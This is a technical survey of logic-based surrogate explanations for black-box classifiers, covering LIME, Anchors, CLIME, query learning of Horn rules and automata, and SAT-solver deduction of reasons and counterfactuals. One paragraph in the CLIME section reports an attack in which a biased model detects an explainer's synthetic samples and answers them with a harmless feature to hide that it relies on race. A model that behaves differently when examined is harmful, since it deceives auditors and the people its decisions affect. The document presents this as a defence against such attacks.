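# Explaining single predictions by deduction over a logical surrogate, and how faithful the explanations are

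## Explaining one prediction through a logical substitute

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research on why a trained model gave the output it did. The most accurate models are often unreadable. A neural network may refuse a loan application, and even an engineer who can print out every one of its parameters may be unable to say why in ordinary terms. One family of methods treats the model as a black box (f), meaning that anyone can observe its outputs but its workings are unavailable or too complex to read. These methods fit a second model, called a surrogate, and look for the reason there. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, define a surrogate as a simple, interpretable model that mimics the predictive behaviour of the black box. A logic surrogate (g) is one that can be expressed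 in a formal logic, such as a decision tree, a random forest rewritten as a Boolean formula, or a logic program. Once g is in that form, a computer can prove statements about it.

### A refused loan in four steps

Refused credit is the usual example in this literature, and the invented one below is small enough to check by hand. A bank's model adds 4 points if an applicant paid a bill late in the past year, 2 for a low income, 1 for high debts and 1 for renting a home. The bank refuses anyone with 6 or more points. Neither the applicant nor the person who has to explain the decision can see the points. In this case, the applicant paid late, has a low income and high debts, and owns a home. The total is 7 points, so the bank refuses.

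The explainer first queries f near the instance, the input whose prediction needs explaining. It makes up similar applicants, submits each one to the model and records the answers. The neighbourhood is the set of inputs near the instance, together with a way of sampling them. The explainer then fits g to the recorded answers. Suppose the result is a small tree that refuses anyone with a late payment who also has a low income or high debts, and approves everyone else.

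The third step deduces a reason from g. The simplest algorithm in Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, starts with all the facts about the instance and tries to drop them one at a time, checking each time whether the remaining facts still guarantee the prediction. It can drop home ownership, because g does not use it. It can also drop the debts, because g predicts refusal for every late payer with a low income. It cannot drop either of the two remaining facts, so the reason is "late payment and low income". If the algorithm had tried to drop the income before the debts, the reason would have been "late payment and high debts". Both are correct reasons for g's prediction. In the fourth step, the explainer gives one of them to the applicant as the reason for the *bank's* decision.

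Fitting g is an inductive step. It generalises from a finite number of answers to applicants nobody asked about, and it can go wrong because the sample missed something or because the permitted kind of model was too simple. Deducing a reason is, as the word suggests, deductive: the conclusion follows from the definition of g, so a correctly working solver cannot be wrong about g. It can easily be wrong about the bank. The tree above errs on exactly one of the sixteen possible applicants, the home owner with a late payment, high debts and an adequate income, whom the bank approves with 5 points and the tree refuses. Because of that one error, "late payment and high debts" does not guarantee a refusal at the bank. The proof could not have exposed the error, since g was the only thing it knew about f. The certainty of the deduction does not repair the induction. (With four facts the explainer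 could query all sixteen combinations and be done. With forty yes-or-no facts there are about a trillion.)

The same gap exists in full-sized systems. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) fits a random forest near the instance, turns the forest into a Boolean formula and passes the formula to a solver. Its central proposition is that the solver's answers are exactly the classifier's sufficient reasons, provided the formula is equivalent to the classifier. When a black box has no workable encoding of its own, the formula is equivalent only to the forest, so the proposition guarantees sufficient reasons only for the forest. The paper reports that the forest generally matches the black box on around 95% of nearby inputs.

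### Surrogates, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

A global surrogate tries to match f over the whole range of inputs that f will meet. Let G be the class of permitted models, for instance all trees up to a certain depth, and let P be a distribution over all inputs. Then:

global: g = the h in G with the smallest Pr[h(z) ≠ f(z)], z drawn from P

A local surrogate only has to match f around one instance x, so a distribution N(x) over the neighbourhood takes the place of P:

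local: g = the h in G with the smallest Pr[h(z) ≠ f(z)], z drawn from N(x)

A small model has less to imitate when it only has to match f locally. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, assume that the line between "yes" and "no" may be arbitrarily complicated overall but is probably simple near any given data point. They argue that a model with a tangled boundary around every training point has probably memorised its data, and so was not a good model. Their assumption is reasonable for most points, but it is not guaranteed to hold for the particular applicant who asks. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that the meaning of a local explanation also depends on the choice of neighbourhood, because that choice determines which part of f the surrogate imitates.

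The two kinds of reason have exact definitions, which Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, sets out for any classifier. A sufficient reason is a minimal set S of the instance's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. For the surrogate:

for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then g(z) = g(x)

and no smaller part of S has this property. Other names for it are "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant". It answers the question "why?".

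A counterfactual is a minimal set C of features whose change alters the prediction:

there is an input z such that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and g(z) ≠ g(x)

again with no smaller set that would do. The formal literature calls a closely related notion a contrastive explanation, and it answers "why not the other outcome?". For the refused applicant, g has two counterfactuals. One is to have no late payment. The other is to raise the income *and* clear the debts. At the bank, a higher income alone would have been enough, since it brings the total down to 5 points. An applicant who followed the surrogate's second suggestion would get the loan, after paying off debts that were no obstacle.

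### Where the approach comes from

People were fitting readable models to opaque ones long before the term "explainable AI" was common. In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, possibly along with interest in neural networks, but has returned in recent years. Some of these methods analyze the network unit by unit. Others, called pedagogical, use only its inputs and outputs, and the surrogate approach developed from these.

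TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, is a good example of a global surrogate. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the target is the network's behaviour and the network can label as many examples as the learner needs. The result is a decision tree with at most 15 internal nodes. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik called this agreement fidelity and reported it separately from accuracy. On a task of recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, the tree gave the right answer in 87.6% of cases but the network's answer in only 85.7%, so it must sometimes have been right where the network was wrong. Those cases are errors in the tree's account of the network, even though they improve its predictions.

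The local version became popular with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME perturbs the instance, queries f on the perturbed copies, and picks the explanation

ξ(x) = the g in G with the smallest L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g approximates f, πₓ gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω penalises complexity. Their version uses linear models with few terms, so the user gets a short list of features with a weight for each. Such lists can be very useful. One text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME's list showed that it leaned on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

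A list of weights still differs from a deduced reason. Suppose LIME recovered the bank's points exactly: 4, 2, 1, 1. The applicant could rank the four facts but could not tell whether a late payment and high debts are enough for a refusal, because that depends on the cutoff. They are enough at a cutoff of 5 but not at 6. Boumazouza and colleagues make the same complaint using a refused applicant who asks what to change to be accepted, a question that feature weights do not straightforwardly answer. Someone who has LIME's complete linear model and its cutoff can deduce sufficient reasons from them. But a deduced reason such as "late payment and low income" does not show that the first fact counts twice as much as the second.

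Two years later the same three researchers moved from weights to rules. An anchor, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it in *Anchors*, is an if-then rule A that the instance satisfies and that almost settles the prediction:

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A] ≥ τ

Anchors sets the threshold τ to 0.95 and, among the rules that pass, prefers the one with the largest coverage, the share of the neighbourhood that satisfies the rule's conditions. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. Anchors tests candidate rules directly on f without fitting a surrogate g, so it gives a statistical estimate about the black box, whereas a deduction from g gives a certainty about the surrogate.

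Logic-based explanation in the strict sense dates from about 2018, and Marques-Silva traces it to two teams working independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compiled a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every input. Ignatiev and colleagues encoded neural networks as systems of constraints. Neither team fitted a surrogate, so their explanations hold for the model itself, but both needed access to the model's internals, and a compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Part of the motivation was dissatisfaction with sampling. Marques-Silva cites an explanation of a declined loan application that fitted an approved application equally well. Logic surrogates combine the queries used in the LIME tradition with the deduction used by these two teams. They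 also inherit the defect Marques-Silva describes, since "late payment and high debts" is true of both the refused applicant and the home owner whom the bank approves.

### Three senses of "faithful"

Nearly all researchers in this area want explanations to be faithful to the model, but "faithful" can refer to at least three properties. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation correspond to how the model behaves near the instance. This property concerns the model's behaviour, which an explanation can match in more than one way.

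*Output fidelity* is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which g and f give the same output. If all sixteen applicants are equally likely, the tree's output fidelity is 15/16, or about 94%.

*Reason validity* is whether a single reason deduced from g also fixes the prediction of f, always or with a stated probability. For the reason "late payment and high debts", only four applicants matter.

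| Income | Home | Points | Bank (f) | Tree (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | owns | 7 | refuse | refuse |
| low | rents | 8 | refuse | refuse |
| adequate | rents | 6 | refuse | refuse |
| adequate | owns | 5 | approve | refuse |

The reason holds for the bank in 75% of cases, so it would fail the 0.95 test for an anchor even though the surrogate that produced it has 94% output fidelity. Conversely, a surrogate with low fidelity can produce a reliable reason. A surrogate that is wrong about every applicant with an adequate income agrees with the bank only half the time, but its reasons for this refusal still include "late payment and low income", which always holds for the bank.

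An explanation has *process faithfulness* if it describes the steps by which f reaches its output. "Late payment and low income" has perfect reason validity, since 4 and 2 already make 6, but the bank's model adds up points and never checks for that pair of facts. If the bank replaced the model with a table of sixteen stored answers, every output and every valid reason would stay the same, even though the table adds no points. Nobody can therefore tell the model from the table by queries alone, or by fitting a surrogate to the answers.

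## Fitting a logical surrogate around a prediction

The loan example had only sixteen possible applicants, so the explainer could have listed them all. Real applicants have incomes in euros, dates of birth and job titles, which allow too many combinations to list. An explainer has to choose which made-up applicants to test on the black box and how to describe them. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that LIME and several rivals share: sample a neighbourhood of the instance, get the black box's output for each sample, optionally give nearer samples more weight, and fit a readable model to the result. For a logical surrogate, the samples must also be converted into conditions that are either true or false.

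Some features are easy to convert into conditions. An occupation with ten possible values becomes ten conditions ("is a nurse", "is a banker" and so on), of which at most one is true. Numbers are harder, because someone has to choose the cut-offs, and a poor choice limits how accurate the surrogate can be. Suppose the bank treats incomes below €28,000 as low, while the explainer's condition is "income below €30,000". Take two home owners who paid late and have no high debts, one earning €27,000 and the other €29,000. The surrogate g receives the same input for both, but the bank refuses the first with 6 points and approves the second with 4. No surrogate that uses these conditions can match both decisions, however many samples it learns from.

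The last step is to measure output fidelity, and it needs fresh samples, since a deep enough tree can simply memorise the ones it learned from. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, point out that earlier methods chose the number of test samples by rule of thumb. They treat the measured fidelity ρ̂ as an estimate of the true fidelity ρ over the whole region, and ask for a guarantee:

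Pr[(1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the user picks the tolerance ε and the acceptable chance of failure δ. Their algorithm first checks whether the fidelity is high enough to be worth estimating precisely, using N = ln(1/δ) / (2ν²) samples for a margin of ν. With a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 15,000 queries to f.

### The neighbourhood sets the question

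Two explainers can each have an output fidelity of 100% on their own neighbourhoods and still give the refused applicant different reasons. Suppose the first samples only people who paid late. Among them, the bank refuses anyone who has a low income, or who has high debts and also rents. A tree can express this rule exactly, and it gives our applicant the reason "low income". The second explainer samples only people with low incomes. Among them, the bank refuses exactly those who paid late, so the reason is "late payment". The first reason distinguishes the applicant from late payers who were accepted, and the second from people with low incomes who were accepted.

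Published methods differ in this way too, though less visibly. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six of them in their paper on explanation objectives. LORE, for example, uses a genetic algorithm to generate similar inputs, some with the same answer and some with the other, while PALEX keeps some of the instance's feature values and replaces the rest with values from real data. Two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations for one prediction about a person in a census data set. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that a practitioner has no way to choose between them, because the question each method answers is left unspecified.

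Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the instance itself is often the wrong place to center the samples, because a surrogate has to learn the decision boundary, where f's answer changes. If the instance lies well inside the region of refusals, a small cloud of samples around it may contain only refusals. The surrogate then predicts refusal for everybody, and the sufficient reason a solver deduces from it is the empty set. With a wide cloud, features that matter almost everywhere can hide the ones that matter near the instance. This can happen with the default version of LIME that they tested, which samples the whole input space but gives nearer points more weight.

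They showed the effect on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the black box. LIME drew similar sloping lines for three instances in different places, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each of them. To fix this, they grow a sphere around the instance until it contains a point that the black box classifies differently, then sample evenly in a ball around *that* point. They scored the surrogates close to each instance using AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.67 for LIME to 0.85 on credit-card client data, and from 0.64 to 0.79 on online news data. Narrowing LIME's weights alone gave 0.70 and 0.67, so most of the gain came from moving the samples.

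Poyiadzi and colleagues note two problems with this remedy: one point may not be enough to capture the boundary, and nobody knows how large the ball should be. For example, our applicant could get the loan with a higher income or with a clean payment record, and a ball around the point where one of these changes the decision may not reach the point where the other does.

A single fidelity score can hide a poor fit near the instance being explained. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment with LIME on 250 instances from census data, in which most samples fell far from each instance and the surrogate agreed with its target more closely there than nearby. The paper recommends checking fidelity at the instance itself as well as on average, and comparing the surrogate with a simple reference predictor. The comparison is needed because if f refuses 95% of a neighbourhood,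 a surrogate that ignores every feature and always predicts refusal has an output fidelity of 95%.

### Letting the user fix the region

Shrotri and colleagues let the user define the region with a Boolean formula. Their tool, CLIME, draws samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy the formula. The user can thus rule out impossible people. In data from a bank's telephone campaign, for instance, a student has to be unmarried and under 35, and a client the bank has never called cannot have a date for the last call. LIME perturbs each feature separately, so it can produce clients who break such rules.

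A formula can also restrict an explanation to a subgroup of inputs. For random forests that predicted whether a bank's client would open a term deposit, the explanations had an average fidelity of 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 when a formula ruled out impossible clients. Fidelity rose to 0.98 when the user also restricted the region to clients the bank had never contacted. This restriction changed the explanations too. Without constraints, they often cited the outcome of the previous contact, which is the same for everyone in this group and so cannot distinguish between them.

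Fidelity rose more on census data. For men without a college degree, explanations of predictions about whether a person earns over $50,000 had a fidelity of 0.68. Adding the condition that their capital gains and losses were unknown raised it to 0.98. Shrotri and colleagues conclude that the user can be confident in these explanations. That is reasonable for men who meet the added condition, but it doesn't improve the explanations for men with known capital gains. It would also be good to know how a constant guess scores in the smaller region, for the reason given above.

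Control over the region also helps against a model built to deceive. In one attack, a biased model detects the artificial samples an explainer sends and answers them using a harmless feature. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important for all 200 instances tested. CLIME instead sampled inputs that differed in at most two conditions from real cases near the instance, which were harder to detect as artificial. On data about reoffending, race was then the most important feature in 60% of the explanations.

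### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

We can make a surrogate more accurate by shrinking the region it has to fit or by allowing it to be more complicated. *Understanding surrogate explanations* treats the size of the region, which it calls coverage, as a third quantity to be traded against accuracy and simplicity. An accurate and readable model of a tiny region is easy to get but of little use outside that region. This coverage differs from an anchor's, which is a share of a fixed neighbourhood.

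Poyiadzi and colleagues tested how the size of the neighbourhood affects a surrogate by sampling 2,000 points from spheres of different sizes around an instance. With a neural network as the black box and a linear surrogate, accuracy generally fell as the sphere grew. The weight of the first feature was positive in the widest sphere but negative in the smaller ones, so a user would have received opposite explanations of that feature's effect. The reversal persisted when they repeated the fit 500 times at each radius, on fresh samples of 200 points. Decision-tree surrogates with no limit on depth became simpler as the sphere shrank. They advise looking at a range of radii instead of trusting one.

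Recent work has mostly tried to raise fidelity with more flexible surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces LIME's straight line with a chain of line segments joined at chosen points. Over five data sets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths, this surrogate's error was on average 64.8% below LIME's. LEMON, which keeps the straight line but samples only within a ball around the instance, cut the error by 47%, so better sampling accounts for much of the improvement. On breast-cancer data with a neural network, at LIME's default width, the flexible surrogate had a higher error than LEMON (0.287 against 0.228).

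*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared three kinds of surrogate for a black-box neural network with four hidden layers: linear models, ordinary decision trees, and neural decision trees, which replace yes-or-no splits with gradual ones. It measured fidelity by R², which is 1 when the surrogate matches the network perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average.

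| Data set | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree, which translates directly into logic, beat the linear model on six of the eight data sets in the study. The neural tree did better still, but its explanations were less consistent. On Digits, the similarity between explanations from repeated runs fell to 0.816, from 0.961 for the ordinary tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos regard the extra variation as a sign of expressive power, but a person who gets two different explanations for the same prediction may disagree. The neural tree's gradual splits also weaken the link to logic. Every leaf can contribute a little to the output, so the conditions on one path no longer guarantee it by themselves, as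 they do in an ordinary tree.

### Learning by questions

All these methods draw their samples at random and then stop. In Dana Angluin's work from the 1980s, a learner instead chooses its questions based on earlier answers. It can ask a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the target accepts a particular input. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and target differ. Angluin's algorithm L* uses these queries to learn a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) states that the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

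*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that finitely many membership answers generally do not identify the target, so the learner also needs equivalence queries. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) separates two requirements for the teacher that answers them: its counterexamples must be genuine, and it must confirm only correct hypotheses. Anyone who can query a black box can meet the first requirement by checking each counterexample, but the second is difficult to meet.

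Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, applied this approach to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in missing words. They wanted Horn rules, which have the form "if all these conditions hold, then so does that one". The conclusion may also be "impossible". Each input described a person's period of birth, continent, occupation and gender, and f accepted it if the model filled in the pronoun that matched the gender. A small invented run shows how the algorithm works:

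1. It starts with no rules, so the hypothesis accepts everyone.
2. A counterexample arrives: a male nurse from Europe, for whom the model filled in "She". The algorithm adds the rule "nurse, male and European is impossible".
3. The next counterexample is a male nurse from Asia. The algorithm keeps only what the two have in common and asks a membership query about a male nurse from an unknown place. If f rejects that too, the shorter rule "nurse and male is impossible" replaces the first one.
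4. If f turns out to accept an input that a rule forbids, the algorithm removes or weakens the rule.

A language model cannot answer an equivalence query, so Blum and colleagues tested each hypothesis on a batch of random inputs and treated it as correct if it survived. This brings back the uncertainty of sampling, because a hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of inputs still passes 300 random tests about 5% of the time. Language models also take sentences as input, not lists of conditions, so a lookup table turned 26 true-or-false conditions into sentences such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", with the opening pronoun missing.

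The third obstacle is that a neural network is unlikely to behave like a set of Horn rules. Suppose f accepts d together with b, and d together with c, but rejects d alone. The original algorithm tries the rules "if d then b" and "if d then c". The two accepted inputs refute both rules, so none are left, and the oracle can keep returning the rejected input as a counterexample forever. The new algorithm detects that d alone is the intersection of the two accepted inputs, so any Horn rule that excluded it would also exclude at least one of them. It therefore sets d alone aside as an exception. It learns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that follow from f. The envelope omits the requirement "b or c", so f can reject an input that no rule forbids. The algorithm always terminates when it has a true equivalence oracle, but it may take exponential time if there are many exceptions.

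With up to 200 equivalence queries per run, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. Under these rules, no nurse is male, and no priest, mathematician, footballer or banker is female. These rules agree with the results of simpler probes. Other rules were stranger, such as "a female diplomat is from Oceania", which appeared in every run on RoBERTa-large. A run with 200 queries took 12 to 13 hours on the smaller models, and because queries were capped, a run could stop before its rules had passed a test. The rules also describe the models' behaviour on only one sentence template, and earlier research found that changing the tense can alter such associations.

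### State machines from transformers

Horn rules suit inputs with a fixed list of features. For sequences of any length, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses an extension of the L* algorithm to extract a Moore machine, a finite automaton that gives an output label in each state. The algorithm keeps a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns, and fills each cell with the transformer's output for the combined sequence. It treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state. Once every state has a definite successor for each symbol, the algorithm proposes a machine. If the machine and the transformer disagree on a sequence, the algorithm uses that counterexample to extend the table.

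Adriaensen and Maene tested a proposed automaton by comparing it with a second one, which they built by dividing up the transformer's internal activations. The method uses these activations, so it is not purely black-box. They tried it on small transformers trained to recognise seven simple languages. For five of the languages, all three runs recovered exactly the automaton that had labelled the training data.

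The extracted machines were most informative when training had gone wrong. One language contained only sequences of ones, and the transformers for it were trained only on valid examples. On a test with valid and invalid sequences, their accuracy over the last ten positions was zero. The extracted machine matched the transformers perfectly, including their errors, and showed why they failed. It had no state for rejecting a sequence after a zero appeared.

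Parity, the language of sequences with an odd number of ones, gave the opposite result. The transformers handled it only on sequences shorter than those in training. Two of the three runs still returned the textbook machine for parity. On the last ten positions of long sequences, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The search for counterexamples apparently didn't include sequences long enough for the transformers to fail.

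Full-sized language models add a difficulty because they output probabilities. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, are equivalent to a structured type of recurrent network, which automata with numerical weights can approximate within controlled error bounds. A learner that works from queries must also decide how close two sets of probabilities need to be to count as the same state. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) concludes that learning with such tolerances is not yet well understood.

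## Deducing reasons and counterfactuals with a SAT solver

After fitting a surrogate, an explainer can deduce reasons from it. For an image classifier, the surrogate may be a forest of ten deep trees over several hundred pixels, which have too many combinations to try them all. In ASTERYX, Boumazouza and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program for the Boolean satisfiability problem, for the deduction. The solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

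The proof is useful here because a set of facts guarantees a prediction exactly when no input with those facts gets a different prediction. Every known algorithm for satisfiability can take exponentially long in the worst case, but according to Marques-Silva, modern solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. They usually take the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", as in (a ∨ ¬b).

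### From trees to clauses

The worked example in the ASTERYX paper uses records of 16 votes in the US Congress. A neural network learned to tell Republicans from Democrats by these votes, with 95.74% accuracy. To explain why it classified one member as a Democrat, Boumazouza and colleagues fitted a random forest of three small trees to the network's answers on similar voting records. The forest had an output fidelity of 91.66% in that neighbourhood. Its prediction is whatever most of its trees predict. If 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", the trees predict "Republican" under these conditions and "Democrat" otherwise:

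- Tree 1: yes on aid to El Salvador, and either no on duty-free exports or yes on freezing physicians' fees.
- Tree 2: yes on the fee freeze, and either no on the synthetic-fuels cutback or yes on the South Africa export act.
- Tree 3: for members who voted yes on the MX missile, yes on education spending and no on the synthetic-fuels cutback. For members who voted no on the missile, yes on the crime bill and yes on aid to El Salvador.

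To turn a tree into clauses, ASTERYX takes every path that ends in "Democrat" and forbids it. Tree 1 has two such paths. One is a no on El Salvador. The other is a yes on El Salvador, a yes on exports and a no on the fee freeze. Negating each path gives one clause:

(salvador) ∧ (¬salvador ∨ ¬exports ∨ fees)

Both clauses are true exactly when tree 1 predicts "Republican". Let the variable t₁ stand for that result, and t₂ and t₃ for the results of the other trees. The forest predicts "Republican" when at least two of the three are true, which again takes only a few clauses:

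(t₁ ∨ t₂) ∧ (t₁ ∨ t₃) ∧ (t₂ ∨ t₃)

Writing a majority this way quickly takes too many clauses. "At least 5 of 10" needs 210, and "at least 50 of 100" needs about 10²⁹. Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that the growth is exponential unless the encoding uses auxiliary variables, which stand for intermediate results as t₁ does. ASTERYX introduces these variables with the standard Tseitin transformation, so the number of clauses grows only in proportion to the size of the original formula.

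A formula can also fail to match its forest in small ways. Ten trees can tie, and under ASTERYX's usual threshold of half the trees, a 5–5 split counts as a positive prediction. Another forest might break the tie differently. Forests in the popular software library scikit-learn average the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, had to override this behaviour because proofs based on their vote-counting formulas would otherwise apply to a slightly different forest.

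ASTERYX assumes that every feature is already true or false. Izza and Marques-Silva also handle numeric features. They collect all the thresholds the forest uses for a feature and give each interval between them its own variable. Nobody has to choose a cut-off such as €30,000 in advance, although the trees can still learn a poor one.

### Contradictions as explanations

The member in the example voted no on the fee freeze, El Salvador and education spending, and yes on the missile. Each of the 16 votes becomes a single-variable clause, such as (¬fees) or (missile). These are the *soft* clauses, which the solver may drop. The *hard* clauses, which it must keep, describe the forest and require it to predict "Republican". Since the forest predicts "Democrat" for this member, the hard and soft clauses contradict each other. Reasons and counterfactuals both come from examining that contradiction.

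A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones, but no longer does if any of its clauses is dropped. The contradiction means that the forest predicts "Democrat" for everyone who cast those votes, however they voted on the other questions. By definition, those votes are a sufficient reason for the forest's prediction. The solver can find such a set by trying to drop one vote at a time, as in the loan example.

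A minimal correction subset is a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal ends the contradiction. With those clauses removed, the solver can find a voting record that the forest classifies as Republican and that matches the member's on all the remaining votes. This record must differ from the member's on *every* vote in the set, since otherwise removing a smaller set would have been enough. Each vote has only two possible values, so flipping all the votes in the set gives the counterfactual.

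When features can take more than two values, an explanation of how to reverse a prediction has to name the new values as well as the features to change. Ji and Darwiche give the example of Susan, an overweight patient over 55 with blood type A, whom a classifier considers susceptible to a disease. Changing her blood type to O and her weight to normal reverses the prediction, but changing them to AB and underweight does not.

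For the member of Congress, the forest has three sufficient reasons:

- no on the fee freeze and no on El Salvador
- no on El Salvador and no on education spending
- no on the fee freeze, yes on the missile and no on education spending

A no on El Salvador is enough for tree 1 to predict "Democrat". In tree 3, the member's path goes through the missile vote and then education spending, but the missile vote isn't needed. If the member had voted no on the missile, tree 3 would have checked the El Salvador vote and still predicted "Democrat". The solver checks both branches, so it finds the pair "El Salvador and education". Someone who followed only the member's path through each tree could easily include the missile vote and miss the pair.

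There are four counterfactuals. In this table, the middle columns list the votes that each one changes in each of the three reasons.

| Votes to flip | In "fees, El Salvador" | In "El Salvador, education" | In "fees, missile, education" | Trees now predicting "Republican" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fees, education | fees | education | fees, education | 2 and 3 |
| El Salvador, education | El Salvador | El Salvador, education | education | 1 and 3 |
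| El Salvador, missile | El Salvador | El Salvador | missile | 1 and 3 |
| fees, El Salvador | fees, El Salvador | El Salvador | fees | 1 and 2 |

No cell in the middle columns can be empty, because a reason left intact would still guarantee "Democrat". Every counterfactual must therefore contain at least one vote from every reason, which makes it a *hitting set* of the reasons. No single vote is enough, because flipping it always leaves some reason intact. For example, flipping only El Salvador leaves "fees, missile, education". Of the six possible pairs, "fees, missile" misses the reason "El Salvador, education", and "missile, education" misses "fees, El Salvador". The other four pairs are the ones in the table. Any three of the four votes include one of those pairs, so no larger set is minimal.

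Conversely, each reason is a minimal set that hits every counterfactual. Marques-Silva traces this duality to research on diagnosing faulty systems. ASTERYX lists the counterfactuals with an existing tool and can then use the duality to derive the reasons. However, there may be exponentially many counterfactuals, so someone who has to list them all first may never get to a reason.

Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that finds both reasons and counterfactuals in a single run. A SAT solver selects a set of features to vary while the rest stay fixed. If some change to the selected features alters the prediction, the set contains a counterfactual. Otherwise, the fixed features contain a reason. The algorithm extracts that counterfactual or reason, adds a clause that prevents it from being found again, and calls the solver for another set.

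Some methods find a simpler kind of reason. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a logic programming language to compute "majority explanations". A majority explanation is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the individual predictions of more than half the trees in a forest. Such a set always fixes the forest's prediction too, but it can include unnecessary features. Suppose three trees predict a, "not a" and b, and both a and b are true. The first two trees always cancel out, so b alone decides the result. But b fixes only one tree, so a majority explanation must also include a.

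### Testing the method on digits

Boumazouza and colleagues tested ASTERYX mainly on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and made every pixel black or white. The black boxes were neural networks with two-valued weights, each trained on a yes-or-no task such as recognizing an 8. For each of about 1,500 images, the neighbourhood consisted of the images within a distance of 250 pixels, which averaged about 200 images. The surrogate was a forest of ten trees with a maximum depth of 24.

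They also used three smaller data sets and counted every instance in them as a neighbour, so those surrogates were effectively global. All figures in the table are averages, except the largest number of counterfactuals.

| Task | Output fidelity | Variables / clauses | Counterfactuals | Largest number | Seconds to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 98% | 1,979 / 5,540 | 35,790 | 285,219 | 21.5 |
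| Digit 2 | 93% | 2,172 / 6,050 | 63,916 | 546,005 | 42.1 |
| Digit 5 | 99% | 2,481 / 6,856 | 99,174 | 633,416 | 77.7 |
| Digit 6 | 96% | 2,270 / 6,293 | 79,520 | 640,868 | 50.9 |
| Digit 8 | 95% | 2,059 / 5,727 | 4,846 | 65,554 | 2.4 |
| SPECT | 99% | 2,758 / 7,921 | 204 | 700 | 0.1 |
| MONKS | 98% | 2,883 / 8,146 | 15 | 41 | 0.03 |
| Breast cancer | 82% | 6,069 / 16,907 | 947 | 5,541 | 1.5 |

The formulas are very small for modern solvers, and ASTERYX built them in one to three seconds on average. Listing every counterfactual took longer, and for digits 2 and 5 at least one image reached the ten-minute limit, so the largest numbers in those rows may be too low.

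The fidelity figures are harder to judge because the paper does not report how a constant guess would score in these neighbourhoods. Across MNIST as a whole, always guessing "not an 8" would be right about nine times in ten.

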